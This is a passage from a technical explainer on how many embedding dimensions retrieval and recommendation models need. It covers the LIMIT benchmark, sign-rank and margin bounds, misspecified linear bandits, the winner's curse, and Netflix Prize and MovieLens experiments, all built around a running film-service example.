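For 20 million films and a margin of γ = 0.1, covering every top-10 set takes at least 153.0/2.398, or 64 dimensions. Covering every top-100 set takes at least 550 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the margin can be at most 0.049 for top-10 sets and 4 × 10⁻¹² for top-100 sets. A number stored in 4 bytes has about seven significant digits, so the second margin would be lost in rounding.

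The bound applies when the model must return a perfect result for every possible set. Weller and colleagues leave open how many fewer dimensions the model would need if it could make some mistakes, such as including one wrong film in a top ten.

### Vectors fitted directly to the answers

Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions an optimiser needs in practice. They gave each item a vector and each pair of items a query vector, then adjusted all the vectors by gradient descent to make each pair the top two items for its query. The task involved no text, and the optimiser trained on the same pairs it was tested on, so an ordinary model should find the task harder. For each number of dimensions, they added items one at a time until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right.

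| Dimensions | Items at which the program failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits the results closely:

n = −10.53 + 4.031d + 0.0520d² + 0.0037d³.

According to this curve, 50 dimensions are enough to represent all pairs among about 780 films, while 20 million films take about 1,750. The volume bound at γ = 0.1 requires only 14 dimensions. The experiment stopped at 45 dimensions and 626 items, so the 1,750 figure is an extrapolation to a catalogue about 32,000 times as large as any that Weller and colleagues tested.

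### LIMIT, a simple search task that embedding models fail

To see whether such limits matter for real text, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing and has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

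The table gives recall, the share of correct documents that appear among the first 2 or first 100 results. Guessing on the small version would give a recall of about 4 percent in the first 2 results.

| Model | Dimensions | Small version, first 2 | Full version, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
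| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per document | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | matches words | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents and the queries together. BM25 does well because the queries repeat the documents' exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

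A shortage of dimensions can't explain most of these failures. In the experiment with free vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for every pair among 46 items, and the models in the table have between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues accept that the small version points to other weaknesses in the models. They also found that scores rise with dimension. On the small version, Promptriever went from 6 percent with 32 dimensions to 54 percent with 4,096. But they made the shorter vectors by cutting off the end of longer ones, which itself harms a model that wasn't trained for it.

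The training experiment by Weller and colleagues also suggests that the main difficulty is learning to place unfamiliar documents correctly. They trained one text model on similar queries about other things and tested it on LIMIT. Its recall in the first ten results never exceeded 2.8 percent. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, its recall in the first two results was 85.5 percent with 32 dimensions and 96.5 percent with 1,024. They take the low recall after training on similar queries as a sign that the task is hard in itself and not merely unfamiliar. The high recall after training on the test queries shows that even 32 dimensions can represent most of the correct answers.

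### How far a tiny margin can go

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite observation, that search systems with about a thousand dimensions work well on huge collections, and ask how this is possible. One of their examples uses 768 dimensions to search about 20 million passages, as many as there are films in the running example.

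Sign rank helps identify which preferences a low-dimensional model cannot express. Consider a table with a yes wherever a person wants a film and a no everywhere else. Its sign rank is the smallest dimension d in which the inner products of person and film vectors can be positive for every yes and negative for every no. These inner products can be arbitrarily close to zero. If each person wants at most k films, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many films there are. If every possible set of k films also occurs and there are more than 3k films, the sign rank is exactly 2k + 1.

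A construction that Alon, Frankl and Rödl published in 1985 shows why 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. Number the films and give film t the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2k)). The score for film t is then a polynomial in t, and the entries of the user vector are its coefficients. A polynomial of degree 2k can cross zero 2k times, so it can rise above zero at each of k wanted films and fall below zero again before the next unwanted one. Suppose someone wants only film 3 out of five. The vector (−8.75, 6, −1) gives the scores

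−3.75, −0.75, 0.25, −0.75, −3.75,

and only film 3 has a positive score.

With 50 dimensions, this method can express every set of up to 24 films from a catalogue of any size. But the margins are too small to be useful in practice. For top-10 sets in the running example, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about 10⁻¹⁵², so a tiny change to a vector could change whether a film counts as in the set.

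Weller and colleagues based the first version of their argument on sign rank. They moved to a bound with a margin because the sign rank of the table of all top-k sets depends only on k, so it does not increase with the size of the catalogue.

### The best possible margin

Even with unlimited dimensions, a model can't always achieve a large margin. Bangachev and colleagues show that the best margin for all top-k sets is about 1/(2√k). For example, if 100 films are chosen at random, the average of their vectors is typically within 1/√100, or 0.1, of the average of all the other films' vectors. A user vector of length 1 can't score the chosen films above the rest by more than that distance on average. The gap is therefore at most about 0.1, and the margin, which is half the gap, is at most about 0.05.

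It follows that no model can achieve γ = 0.1 for all top-k sets once k is above about 25. The lower bound of 550 dimensions for top-100 sets is correct, but no number of dimensions is enough to achieve that margin. A margin of 0.04 is achievable, and the same formula still gives a lower bound of 405 dimensions. The table compares the results for 20 million films.

| Size of set (k) | Dimensions if any margin will do | Minimum dimensions by the volume bound, γ = 0.1 | Best margin in any dimension |
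|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 21 | 64 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 201 | 550 (unachievable) | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 4,546 (unachievable) | 0.016 |

The main theorem of Bangachev and colleagues is that order k log n dimensions are enough to come close to the best margin. Their proof starts with ideal vectors in a very large space and projects them at random into a smaller one. An older approach preserved the score of every film for every user vector, which takes order k² log n dimensions because there are so many possible sets. The new proof preserves only the lengths of certain averages of the film vectors, then shows that suitable user vectors must exist. Bangachev and colleagues also prove that order k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary, so the result can't improve much.

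Because of the logarithm, dimension grows slowly with the size of the catalogue. Going from 20 million to 20 billion films raises log n by only 41 percent. But the theorem doesn't determine how many dimensions a particular service needs. With the constants in the published proof, reaching half of the best margin for top-10 sets would take about 60 million dimensions, more than the number of films.

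The running example falls in a range that neither paper resolves. For top-10 sets, 50 dimensions are more than the 21 that suffice with a tiny margin, but fewer than k log n, which is 168 before any constant factor. Bangachev and colleagues have a construction for intermediate cases that achieves a margin of around 1/n with on the order of k² dimensions, but they acknowledge that the upper and lower bounds don't meet in this range. For 50 dimensions and top-10 sets, the best margin is known only to lie between 10⁻¹⁵² and 0.049.

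### The effect of the training loss

Five dimensions are enough in principle for every pair, but the free vectors in Weller and colleagues' experiment needed 45 for about 600 items. Bangachev and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the loss function. The experiment used InfoNCE, a version of the softmax loss for two-tower networks, in which the probabilities of all the items sum to 1. That works well when there is one right answer, but when there are two, raising the probability of one leaves less for the other.

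Suppose Ana wants films A and B, and both score far above every other film. If their scores are equal, each has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is −2 ln 0.5 = 1.39. If A leads B by 2 points, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss rises to 2.25. The top two films are correct in both cases, but training still pushes their scores together, which constrains the vectors more than a correct top-2 set requires.

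The sigmoid loss avoids the conflict by treating each film as a separate yes-or-no question. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with both losses on 20 to 240 items, training for 100,000 steps per run. InfoNCE behaved much as it had for Weller and colleagues. For pairs, the sigmoid loss needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of items. Its margins were consistently larger than InfoNCE's. Results were similar for sets of three, tested on up to 120 items.

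The estimate of 1,750 dimensions for 20 million films therefore mostly reflects the training method. The new experiment is also limited, since it used only 240 items, even fewer than 626, and no real text or ratings. Bangachev and colleagues say that InfoNCE may still have advantages on real data. Weller and colleagues had already noted that the sigmoid loss seems to need fewer dimensions when no margin is required, and that developers of text search rarely use it because it has performed worse for text search.

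The two papers agree that a model with few dimensions cannot have a comfortable margin for every large top-k set, and that the number of dimensions needed for such a margin grows roughly in proportion to k and only slowly with n. They differ mainly over how much this matters. Weller and colleagues expect searches to require more and more combinations of documents, while Bangachev and colleagues think low-dimensional systems work because the required dimension grows on the order of k log n.

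### Which sets people want

The catalogue has about 10⁵⁷² possible top-100 sets, but 100 million subscribers can want at most 100 million of them at once. The volume argument applies to any collection of different sets of equal size, including this smaller one. With γ = 0.1, it gives a minimum of log(100,000,000)/log 11, which rounds up to eight dimensions. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out 50 dimensions for the sets that people want, though those sets might still be arranged in a way that no 50-dimensional model can reproduce.

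Badreddine and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing every possible table and representing one particular table. They study knowledge graphs, which record facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. For a particular table, the dimension needed to rank every yes above every no is at least its sign rank minus 1. Computing the sign rank exactly is impractical for large tables, but the polynomial construction gives an upper limit that depends on how the wanted items are arranged. If the service can sort its films into a single list in which each person's wanted films form at most three unbroken runs, such as Nordic crime, space operas and cooking documentaries, then seven dimensions are enough, because each run needs two zero crossings even if it contains thousands of films. If the wanted films are scattered, each film may need its own two crossings.

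Searches are more likely than tastes to produce scattered sets. Weller and colleagues point to queries that join unrelated conditions, such as novels from a certain year or by a certain author. With enough conditions, a user can pick out almost any set of documents. They also measured how much the correct answers to different queries overlap. LIMIT scored 28.5, while four collections that researchers usually test on scored 0.6 or less. Those four, however, contain only a tiny sample of the queries that people could ask.

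A shared account can cause a similar problem for a film service. If Ana watches horror and her children watch cartoons, the account's favourites form two separate groups. In an inner-product model, a film whose vector lies halfway between those of a horror film and a cartoon gets the average of their scores, so it ranks at least as high as one of them, even if nobody in the family wants a frightening cartoon. The service can avoid this by giving each account several vectors.

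There is some evidence that low dimension causes errors in practice. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* measures how search results vary with dimension, and *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) links low dimension to recommendations that favour popular items. Badreddine and colleagues replaced the single output softmax in their models with a mixture of several, which removes the limit on rank. Rankings improved on large, dense graphs, and the change added far fewer parameters than increasing the dimension would have.

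## Theory: how errors in the vectors become errors in the choice

Suppose the film vectors are accurate enough that some user vector u predicts Ana's true score for every film to within ε. If the service knew u and recommended the film with the highest prediction, her true score for that film would be at most 2ε below her score for her favourite. In the worst case, the prediction is ε too high for the recommended film and ε too low for her favourite. With ε = 0.1 stars, the gap would be at most 0.2 stars.

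But the service has to estimate u from Ana's answers, and each answer includes a part of her taste that the vectors can't express. Fitting a user vector carries these errors over to other films and can enlarge them. For example, with d = 1, film P has the vector 0.1, film Q has the vector 1, and Ana's number is 3, so the model should predict 0.3 for P and 3 for Q. Her true score for P is 0.4, only 0.1 higher. If the service asks only about P, it estimates her number as 0.4/0.1 = 4 and predicts 4 for Q, a point too high. If it asks about Q instead, its estimate of her number is off by at most 0.1.

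### One good film hidden among millions

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed how badly learning can go even with a small ε. Their setting is a program that makes a series of decisions, only one of which leads to a reward at the end. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a single choice. For films, it works as follows:

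1. Give every film a vector of length 1, so that the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −ε and ε. All the vectors are then nearly at right angles to one another.
2. Let Ana's true score be 1 for one film and 0 for every other film.
3. Use the vector of that one film as her user vector. The model then predicts exactly 1 for the film she likes and between −ε and ε for all the others, so the approximation error is at most ε.

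The same film vectors work equally well whichever film Ana likes, so they contain no information about which one it is. Each time the service asks about a film she doesn't like, her score of 0 rules out only that film. If her favourite is equally likely to be any of the 20 million, the service has to ask about 10 million films on average.

Such vectors exist whenever d is at least 8 ln(n)/ε². The important quantity is the favourite's lead over the other films, relative to ε. For 20 million films, this bound gives 135 dimensions for a lead of ε, about 540 for 2ε, and about 13,400 for 10ε.

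A lead of up to 2ε can stay hidden in any number of dimensions, so the figure of 135 is less alarming than it looks. A user vector of 50 zeros predicts 0 for every film. If Ana's true score is ε for one film and −ε for all the others, these predictions are never off by more than ε, but they don't help the service find the good film. The nearly orthogonal vectors therefore add something new only for leads above 2ε. With 50 dimensions, the formula covers a catalogue of only about 500 films, even for a lead of ε. The formula therefore neither shows nor rules out that a film more than 2ε ahead can stay hidden in the running example.

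Du and colleagues point out that random vectors almost always produce a hard case of this kind. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) concludes that a small approximation error doesn't by itself show that vectors are informative. Given enough dimensions, vectors chosen without any knowledge of people's tastes can achieve the same error. A small error is better evidence that the vectors are informative when the model has few dimensions.

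### A guarantee from about 290 test films

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a positive result. By asking about at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen films, the service can always find one whose true score is within about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With d = 50, that means about 290 questions and a loss of at most 22ε. An approximation error of 0.1 stars can therefore cost Ana up to 2.2 stars, nearly half the width of the MovieLens scale.

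The service needs test films whose vectors reach far in every direction, as film Q's did in one dimension. It gives each test film a weight ρ, so that the weights add up to 1, and computes G = Σ ρ v vᵀ. For any film b in the catalogue, bᵀG⁻¹b measures how strongly errors on the test films can affect the prediction for b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best weights bring the largest of these numbers down to exactly d. Slightly worse weights keep them all below 2d while using only about 290 films.

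The rest of the proof is short:

1. The service asks Ana to score the test films and fits her vector by weighted least squares. Each score differs from u · v by at most ε.
2. These differences change the prediction for film b by at most ε times the weighted average of |bᵀG⁻¹v| over the test films.
3. An average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square, which here is √(bᵀG⁻¹b). This is at most √(2d), or 10.
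4. The model's own error on film b can add another ε, so every prediction is within 11ε of the true score.
5. The service may overrate the film it picks by 11ε and underrate Ana's favourite by 11ε, which gives 22ε.

With the best possible weights, which may require up to 1,275 test films, the limit falls to about 16ε. Van Roy and Dong's method instead uses earlier answers to choose each question. It asks about the film whose predicted score differs most across the user vectors that still fit Ana's answers. Its guarantee is weaker here. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, it allows about 800 questions and a loss of 0.58, while the guarantee from Lattimore and colleagues allows 290 questions and a loss of 0.22.

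The test films depend only on the film vectors, so the service can select them once and use them for every new subscriber. Selecting them takes roughly nd² steps, or 50 billion, which a computer can manage. Getting accurate scores from subscribers is harder. The theorem assumes that Ana gives an exact score for each film, but she may never have seen the films with the most useful vectors. If she rounds her scores to half stars, the worst error in a prediction rises from 1.1 to 3.6 stars, which is too large for the guarantee to be much use.

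These figures describe cases in which all the errors push the prediction for one film in the same direction. For a particular catalogue, the service can replace √(2d) with a measure that Lattimore and colleagues call λ. This is the most extreme score that any user vector can predict for another film if its predicted scores for the test films all lie between −1 and 1. If λ is 3, for example, the answers determine every score to within about 7ε. Computing λ for a given set of test films means solving a linear program for each film, but finding the set with the smallest λ is much harder.

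### Low average error and bad choices

The factor √d doesn't appear when the service is judged by its average error. Suppose it learns from m randomly chosen films and then predicts Ana's scores for other films chosen in the same way. Under mild conditions, Lattimore and colleagues note, the average squared error is of order

d/m + ε².

The first term is estimation error, and the second is approximation error with no multiplier. With ε = 0.1, the typical error settles at around 0.1 stars, whether the model has 50 dimensions or 5,000.

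Researchers measure this kind of error on held-out ratings, but a low value doesn't guarantee good recommendations. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.80 stars, and it then starts to overrate one film in 10,000 by three stars. If these errors are unrelated to the existing ones, the typical error rises only from 0.8000 to 0.8006. But in a catalogue of 20 million, that is 2,000 overrated films, which could fill most of Ana's first thousand recommendations.

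*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a penalty on large entries can also cause this problem. The penalty makes predictions stable but biased, and the bias can be large for rare cases without noticeably raising the average error on past data. A procedure that searches for the highest prediction tends to find those rare cases. For a film catalogue, these would be films with few ratings or people with unusual tastes.

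### Picking the highest of 20 million predictions

Choosing the film with the highest predicted rating favors overrated films, even if the errors are random and average zero for every film. If the errors in 20 million predictions are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 5.4 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, the model overrates some film by about 1.6 stars. If Ana liked all films equally, that film would be the top recommendation.

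In reality she likes some films much more than others, which reduces the problem. Suppose her true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars and the errors are independent of them, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and true differences account for 64 percent of their variance. On average, a film's true score is therefore 64 percent as far above her mean as its prediction.

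| | Stars above Ana's average film |
|---|---|
| Highest prediction | 2.70 |
| True score of the film with that prediction | 1.73 |
| True score of her favourite film | 2.16 |

The service overestimates its top recommendation by 0.97 stars, but Ana loses only 0.43 stars by not getting her favourite. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after an experiment, notes that researchers use the term "winner's curse" for different quantities. Some mean the chosen film's predicted score minus its true score, which is 0.97 stars here. Others mean the highest prediction minus the favourite's true score, which is 0.54 stars.

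*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the overestimate from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. So the highest prediction is, on average, at least as high as the best true score. This holds whenever the errors average zero for each film, even if they are not independent or normal.

An error in Ana's own vector causes similar errors in the scores of similar films, so the errors are not independent across films. If all film vectors have the same length and point evenly in all directions, an error in her vector can't change any film's score by more than √d times the typical amount, or about 7.1 times when d = 50. The change reaches this limit for a film whose vector points in the same direction as the error.

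The service can correct the overestimate by moving every prediction toward the average. In the example, it would multiply each film's distance from the average by 0.64. *Calibration Matters* (2022) proposes a discount of this kind for large advertising systems, which overestimate the ads they select. But discounting every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the order of the films, so Ana still gets the same film and still loses 0.43 stars.

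The order can change if the discount depends on how reliable each prediction is. Suppose a popular film has a prediction 1.5 stars above average with an error of 0.1 stars, and an obscure film has a prediction 1.8 stars above average with an error of 0.6. With true scores spread as before, the best estimates are 1.41 for the popular film and 0.55 for the obscure one, so the popular film now ranks first. The service may then never discover that Ana would love the obscure film, because it doesn't recommend that film to her. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also takes reliability into account, by calculating the best available trade-offs between a high predicted gain and a high z-score, which is an estimate divided by its uncertainty.

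### One wrongly modelled film

A service that recommends a film every evening can learn from each response. Its regret over T evenings is the total gap between the true score of Ana's favourite film and the true scores of the films it recommended. If the inner-product model is exactly right, good methods keep regret to order d√T, so the average regret per evening shrinks toward zero as T grows.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any method with this guarantee can fail if the model is wrong about a single film. The proof starts with a catalogue of about √T films that fits the model exactly. To keep its regret low, the method can make only about √T recommendations of poor films in total, so at least one poor film gets only a few, however large T is. Now suppose Ana's true score for this film is the highest in the catalogue. The method still recommends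 it only a few times, too few to detect the difference, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

If the neglected film is 0.05 stars better than the film Ana gets instead, she loses 0.05 stars each evening. Ghosh and colleagues also show that a standard method can keep choosing the worse of two films forever. Suppose the films have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and 2, and her true scores are −1 and −0.5. After enough evenings with the first film, the method estimates her number as −1 and predicts a score of 2 × −1 = −2 for the second. It keeps recommending the first film because her responses to that film are consistent with its estimate.

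When every film may be wrong by up to ε, the method of Lattimore and colleagues has regret of order

√(dT ln(nT)) + εT√d ln T.

The average loss from the first term disappears over time, but the loss from the second remains. With ε = 0.1 and d = 50, the remaining loss is 0.71 stars per evening, ignoring constants and the logarithm. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020), Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues obtain the same √d factor when the available films change from visit to visit. Their method experiments more widely to allow for errors in the model, but it requires the value of ε in advance. Later methods don't. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends their guarantee to cases where the circumstances of each visit depend on those of the last, still with a loss of order ε√d per visit.

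### Testing the model and correcting individual films

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing whether the model fits before relying on it. In the running example, the service would ask Ana about 51 films, fit her vector to 50 of the scores and predict the last one. If the prediction misses by more than random error could explain, the service stops using the vectors and learns about each film separately.

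This works only if the model is wrong about many films. If it's wrong about just one, the chance that 51 random films include it is about one in 390,000. Learning about each film separately is also impractical here, because the guaranteed regret, of order √(nT), improves on the trivial bound of order T only after more than 20 million evenings.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the vectors and add a correction for each film. A film's offset already corrects errors that most people share, but the service can estimate an error specific to Ana only from her own response to that film. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars and the random errors in her ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4. If she rates a film one star above its prediction, the service should raise its estimate of her true score by 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.36 stars.

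Such corrections are most useful on a shortlist. After the 290 test questions, every prediction is within 11ε of the true score, so Ana's favourite must be among the films whose predicted scores are within 22ε of the highest prediction. The service can ask about those films directly. In the hard case above, the shortlist may be the whole catalogue, but checking it could be practical if few films have predictions near the top.

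In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) study how to find every option within a chosen tolerance of the best, instead of only one. Their main application is drug discovery, where a slightly less potent compound may later turn out to have fewer side effects. Their method chooses measurements that best distinguish pairs of options, and they extend its guarantees to models with approximation error. A film service could also use a set of good candidates to choose films based on qualities that the vectors miss.

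### Errors that shrink near the best film

The approximation error counts a mistake about a film Ana would hate as much as a mistake about one of her favourites. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, use a condition that allows larger errors for worse films:

| prediction − true score | ≤ ρ × (best true score − true score), with ρ below 1.

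If ρ is 0.1, the prediction may be off by up to 0.3 stars for a film three stars below the best, but by only 0.01 stars for a film 0.1 stars below. The prediction for her favourite must be exact. Every other film's prediction then stays below the favourite's, so the best possible user vector ranks the right film first even if many of its other predictions are far off.

Liu and colleagues prove that regret can again grow only as √T if ρ is at most of order 1/√d, which is 0.14 for 50 dimensions if the constant is 1. It isn't enough for the best user vector to rank the right film first, because the service still has to find that vector. In the hard case with nearly orthogonal vectors, ρ = ε, because the prediction for the hidden film is exact and every other film is one point worse and off by at most ε. But that construction needs ρ to be at least √(8 ln(n)/d), which is well above 1/√d.

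The condition is hard to check in practice, since the service would have to know Ana's favourite film and her true score for it. It also fails if the model underrates her favourite even slightly, which seems most likely for films that few people have rated.

### Sparse preferences and the number of dimensions

Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic that sparsity could remove the √d factor. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that it can, but their method can require a very large number of questions. If only s of Ana's 50 entries are nonzero, the method finds a film within a constant multiple of ε of the best. It lists candidate vectors, covering the possible sets of nonzero entries and a fine grid of values for them. It then looks for a film for which two candidates give clearly different predictions, asks Ana about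 it and discards a candidate that her answer contradicts.

The number of questions is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s entries from d. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, one nonzero entry takes 500 questions and two take 122,500. Five take about 212 billion, so asking about every film would take fewer questions. Dong and Yang prove that exponential growth in s is unavoidable for a loss of order ε. If the service accepts a loss of order sε, the number of questions grows only polynomially. With five nonzero entries, the factor multiplying ε in the loss would then be 5 instead of √50, or about 7. These results assume that a sparse vector fits Ana's scores to within ε.

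The service can also change the number of dimensions. More dimensions lower ε but raise √d, and the guaranteed loss depends on their product. Going from 50 to 200 dimensions doubles √d, so the guarantee improves only if ε falls by more than half. The thesis *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) studies how to choose the dimension under this tradeoff. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that chooses among M sets of vectors while making recommendations. Its regret is at most on the order of ln M times that of the best set, but the proof assumes that every set fits the person's preferences exactly.

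## Experiments on recorded ratings and choices

To find out how many dimensions real tastes need, researchers usually hide part of a record of ratings or views, train a model on the rest and have it predict the hidden part. For star ratings, they report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The "typical miss" given earlier for Salako's models is an RMSE. For views or purchases, the model ranks the items missing from a person's visible history, and the researchers check how high the hidden items rank. Recall in the top 20 is the share of a person's hidden items that the model ranks in its top 20. Precision is the share of those 20 items that were hidden.

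### The Netflix Prize

Netflix used this design for the public contest it opened in October 2006. It released 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 people, and offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings with 10 percent less error than Netflix's own system, Cinematch. Koren (2009) explains in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that Netflix took each person's last nine ratings, or fewer for people with short histories, and split them at random into a practice set, a leaderboard set and a secret set. Contestants received the ratings in the practice set. Netflix published each team's error on the leaderboard set but chose the winner on the secret set, so that nobody could tune a model to the final test by submitting many entries.

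Predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of 1.054 on the leaderboard set, and Cinematch scored 0.9514. In 2009 the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567 on the secret set, a 10.06 percent improvement over Cinematch's score on that set. Its entry blended the predictions of hundreds of models. The table gives the leaderboard errors of some of Koren's individual models, which let tastes change over time.

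| | 20 dimensions | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 0.8914 | 0.8814 | 0.8815 | – |
| Most accurate model | – | 0.8777 | 0.8769 | 0.8762 |

Going from 20 to 200 dimensions lowered the error by 0.010. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, point out that the leading teams needed a year for a gain of that size. Going from 200 to 2,000 dimensions lowered the error by only another 0.0015. Koren used the same penalties and step sizes for every dimension, so the larger models might have improved more with settings chosen for them. In their article on matrix factorisation, Koren and colleagues also plot the error of five versions of the model, the largest with 1,500 dimensions, and all five became more accurate with more dimensions.

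Better modelling could reduce error more than extra dimensions. Pragmatic Theory's *8756* (2009), a blog post by a team that later joined the winners, reports a 200-dimensional model with an error of 0.8790. The team combined it with ideas from their own model and lowered the error to 0.8756, still with 200 dimensions. Koren's model had a slightly higher error with 2,000 dimensions.

### MovieLens 32M and the strength of the penalty

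The 2026 study by Salako seems to contradict the Netflix results. He concludes that small, firmly penalised models generalise better than large ones, because his error on held-out ratings was lowest with 10 dimensions. For each dimension he tried two weights on the rating errors and three on the penalty. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which vectors fit best, so his six combinations amount to five penalty strengths, one of which he ran twice. Sorted by strength, with the two equivalent runs averaged, his held-out errors are:

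| Penalty strength | 2 dimensions | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.965 | 1.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.936 | 1.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.904 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.883 | 0.967 |
| 2.5 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.857 | 0.930 |

The penalty hardly matters with 2 dimensions, but with 100, the strongest penalty gives an error 0.14 stars lower than the weakest. This is good evidence that large models overfit when the penalty is too weak. However, he didn't try penalties strong enough to show how many dimensions work best.

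Salako also chose his settings using the same held-out ratings on which he reports his results. This favours settings that happen to suit those ratings, but the effect is probably small because there are more than six million ratings.

Rendle and colleagues got the opposite result on MovieLens 10M, an older release with about a third as many ratings. With careful tuning, the error fell from 0.7756 with 64 dimensions to 0.7720 with 512. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of vectors instead of choosing one, reached 0.7633 with 512 dimensions. Both studies held out ratings at random, which is an easier test than the one Netflix used. The model can learn from ratings a person gave after the hidden ones, and people with long histories supply most of the test ratings.

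Salako's ranking scores don't clearly favour 10 dimensions either. He made top-ten lists for 3,000 people and counted a film as a hit if the person's hidden rating was at least 3.5 stars. With the strongest penalty, precision fell from 4.3 percent with 10 dimensions to 2.0 percent with 100, but recall rose from 2.6 to 11.5 percent. Precision counts every hit equally, while recall gives a hit more weight if the person has few hidden favourites. The 10-dimensional model therefore found more hits in total, but the 100-dimensional model seems to have done better for people with few hidden favourites.

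### Ranking tests with thousands of dimensions

Rendle and colleagues (2021) tested the ranking of films on MovieLens 20M and of songs on the Million Song Dataset, a collection of listening histories. They excluded 10,000 film viewers and 50,000 listeners from the training data. They then computed a vector for each of these people from 80 percent of their history and looked for the other 20 percent in the ranking. As in Ana's case, the item vectors are fixed when the new person arrives, but Ana starts with no history.

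The best models had 2,048 dimensions for 20,108 films and 8,192 dimensions for 41,140 songs. Accuracy levelled off at around 1,024 dimensions for films, but only at around 8,192 for songs. Rendle and colleagues applied the settings tuned for the largest models to the smaller ones, which puts the smaller ones at a disadvantage. They also found that accuracy stopped improving as they added dimensions when the penalty was the same for every person and item, but improved further when the penalty grew with the length of each history. Salako used the same penalty for everyone, which may be another reason his large models did badly.

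A method called EASE helps show how much the low-rank restriction reduces accuracy. It learns a separate weight for every pair of items, so its scores need not have low rank. Its recall in the top 20 was 33.3 percent for songs, against 30.9 percent for the 8,192-dimensional vectors. For films, the vectors did slightly better (39.5 against 39.1 percent). The restriction may therefore have reduced accuracy on songs but apparently not on films, although the methods differ in other ways too. For 20 million films, EASE would need 400 trillion weights, which at 4 bytes each would take up 1.6 million gigabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the film vectors in the running example.

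### The dispute over baselines

Comparing a new method with older ones, called baselines, means little unless the baselines are well tuned. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of those seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

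One of the simple methods recommends items whose audiences overlap with those of items the person already likes. Another moves at random from a person to an item they chose, then to someone else who chose it, and then to another item chosen by that second person. The researchers tried 35 settings for each simple method and used the published best settings for the neural ones. On data from Pinterest, a neural method called CMN put the hidden item in the top five for 68.7 percent of people, while a version of the random-step method did so for 70.2 percent. On Epinions, a product-review site, CMN reached 42 percent, compared with 54 percent for a list of the most popular items that was the same for everyone.

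A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), similarly reports that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

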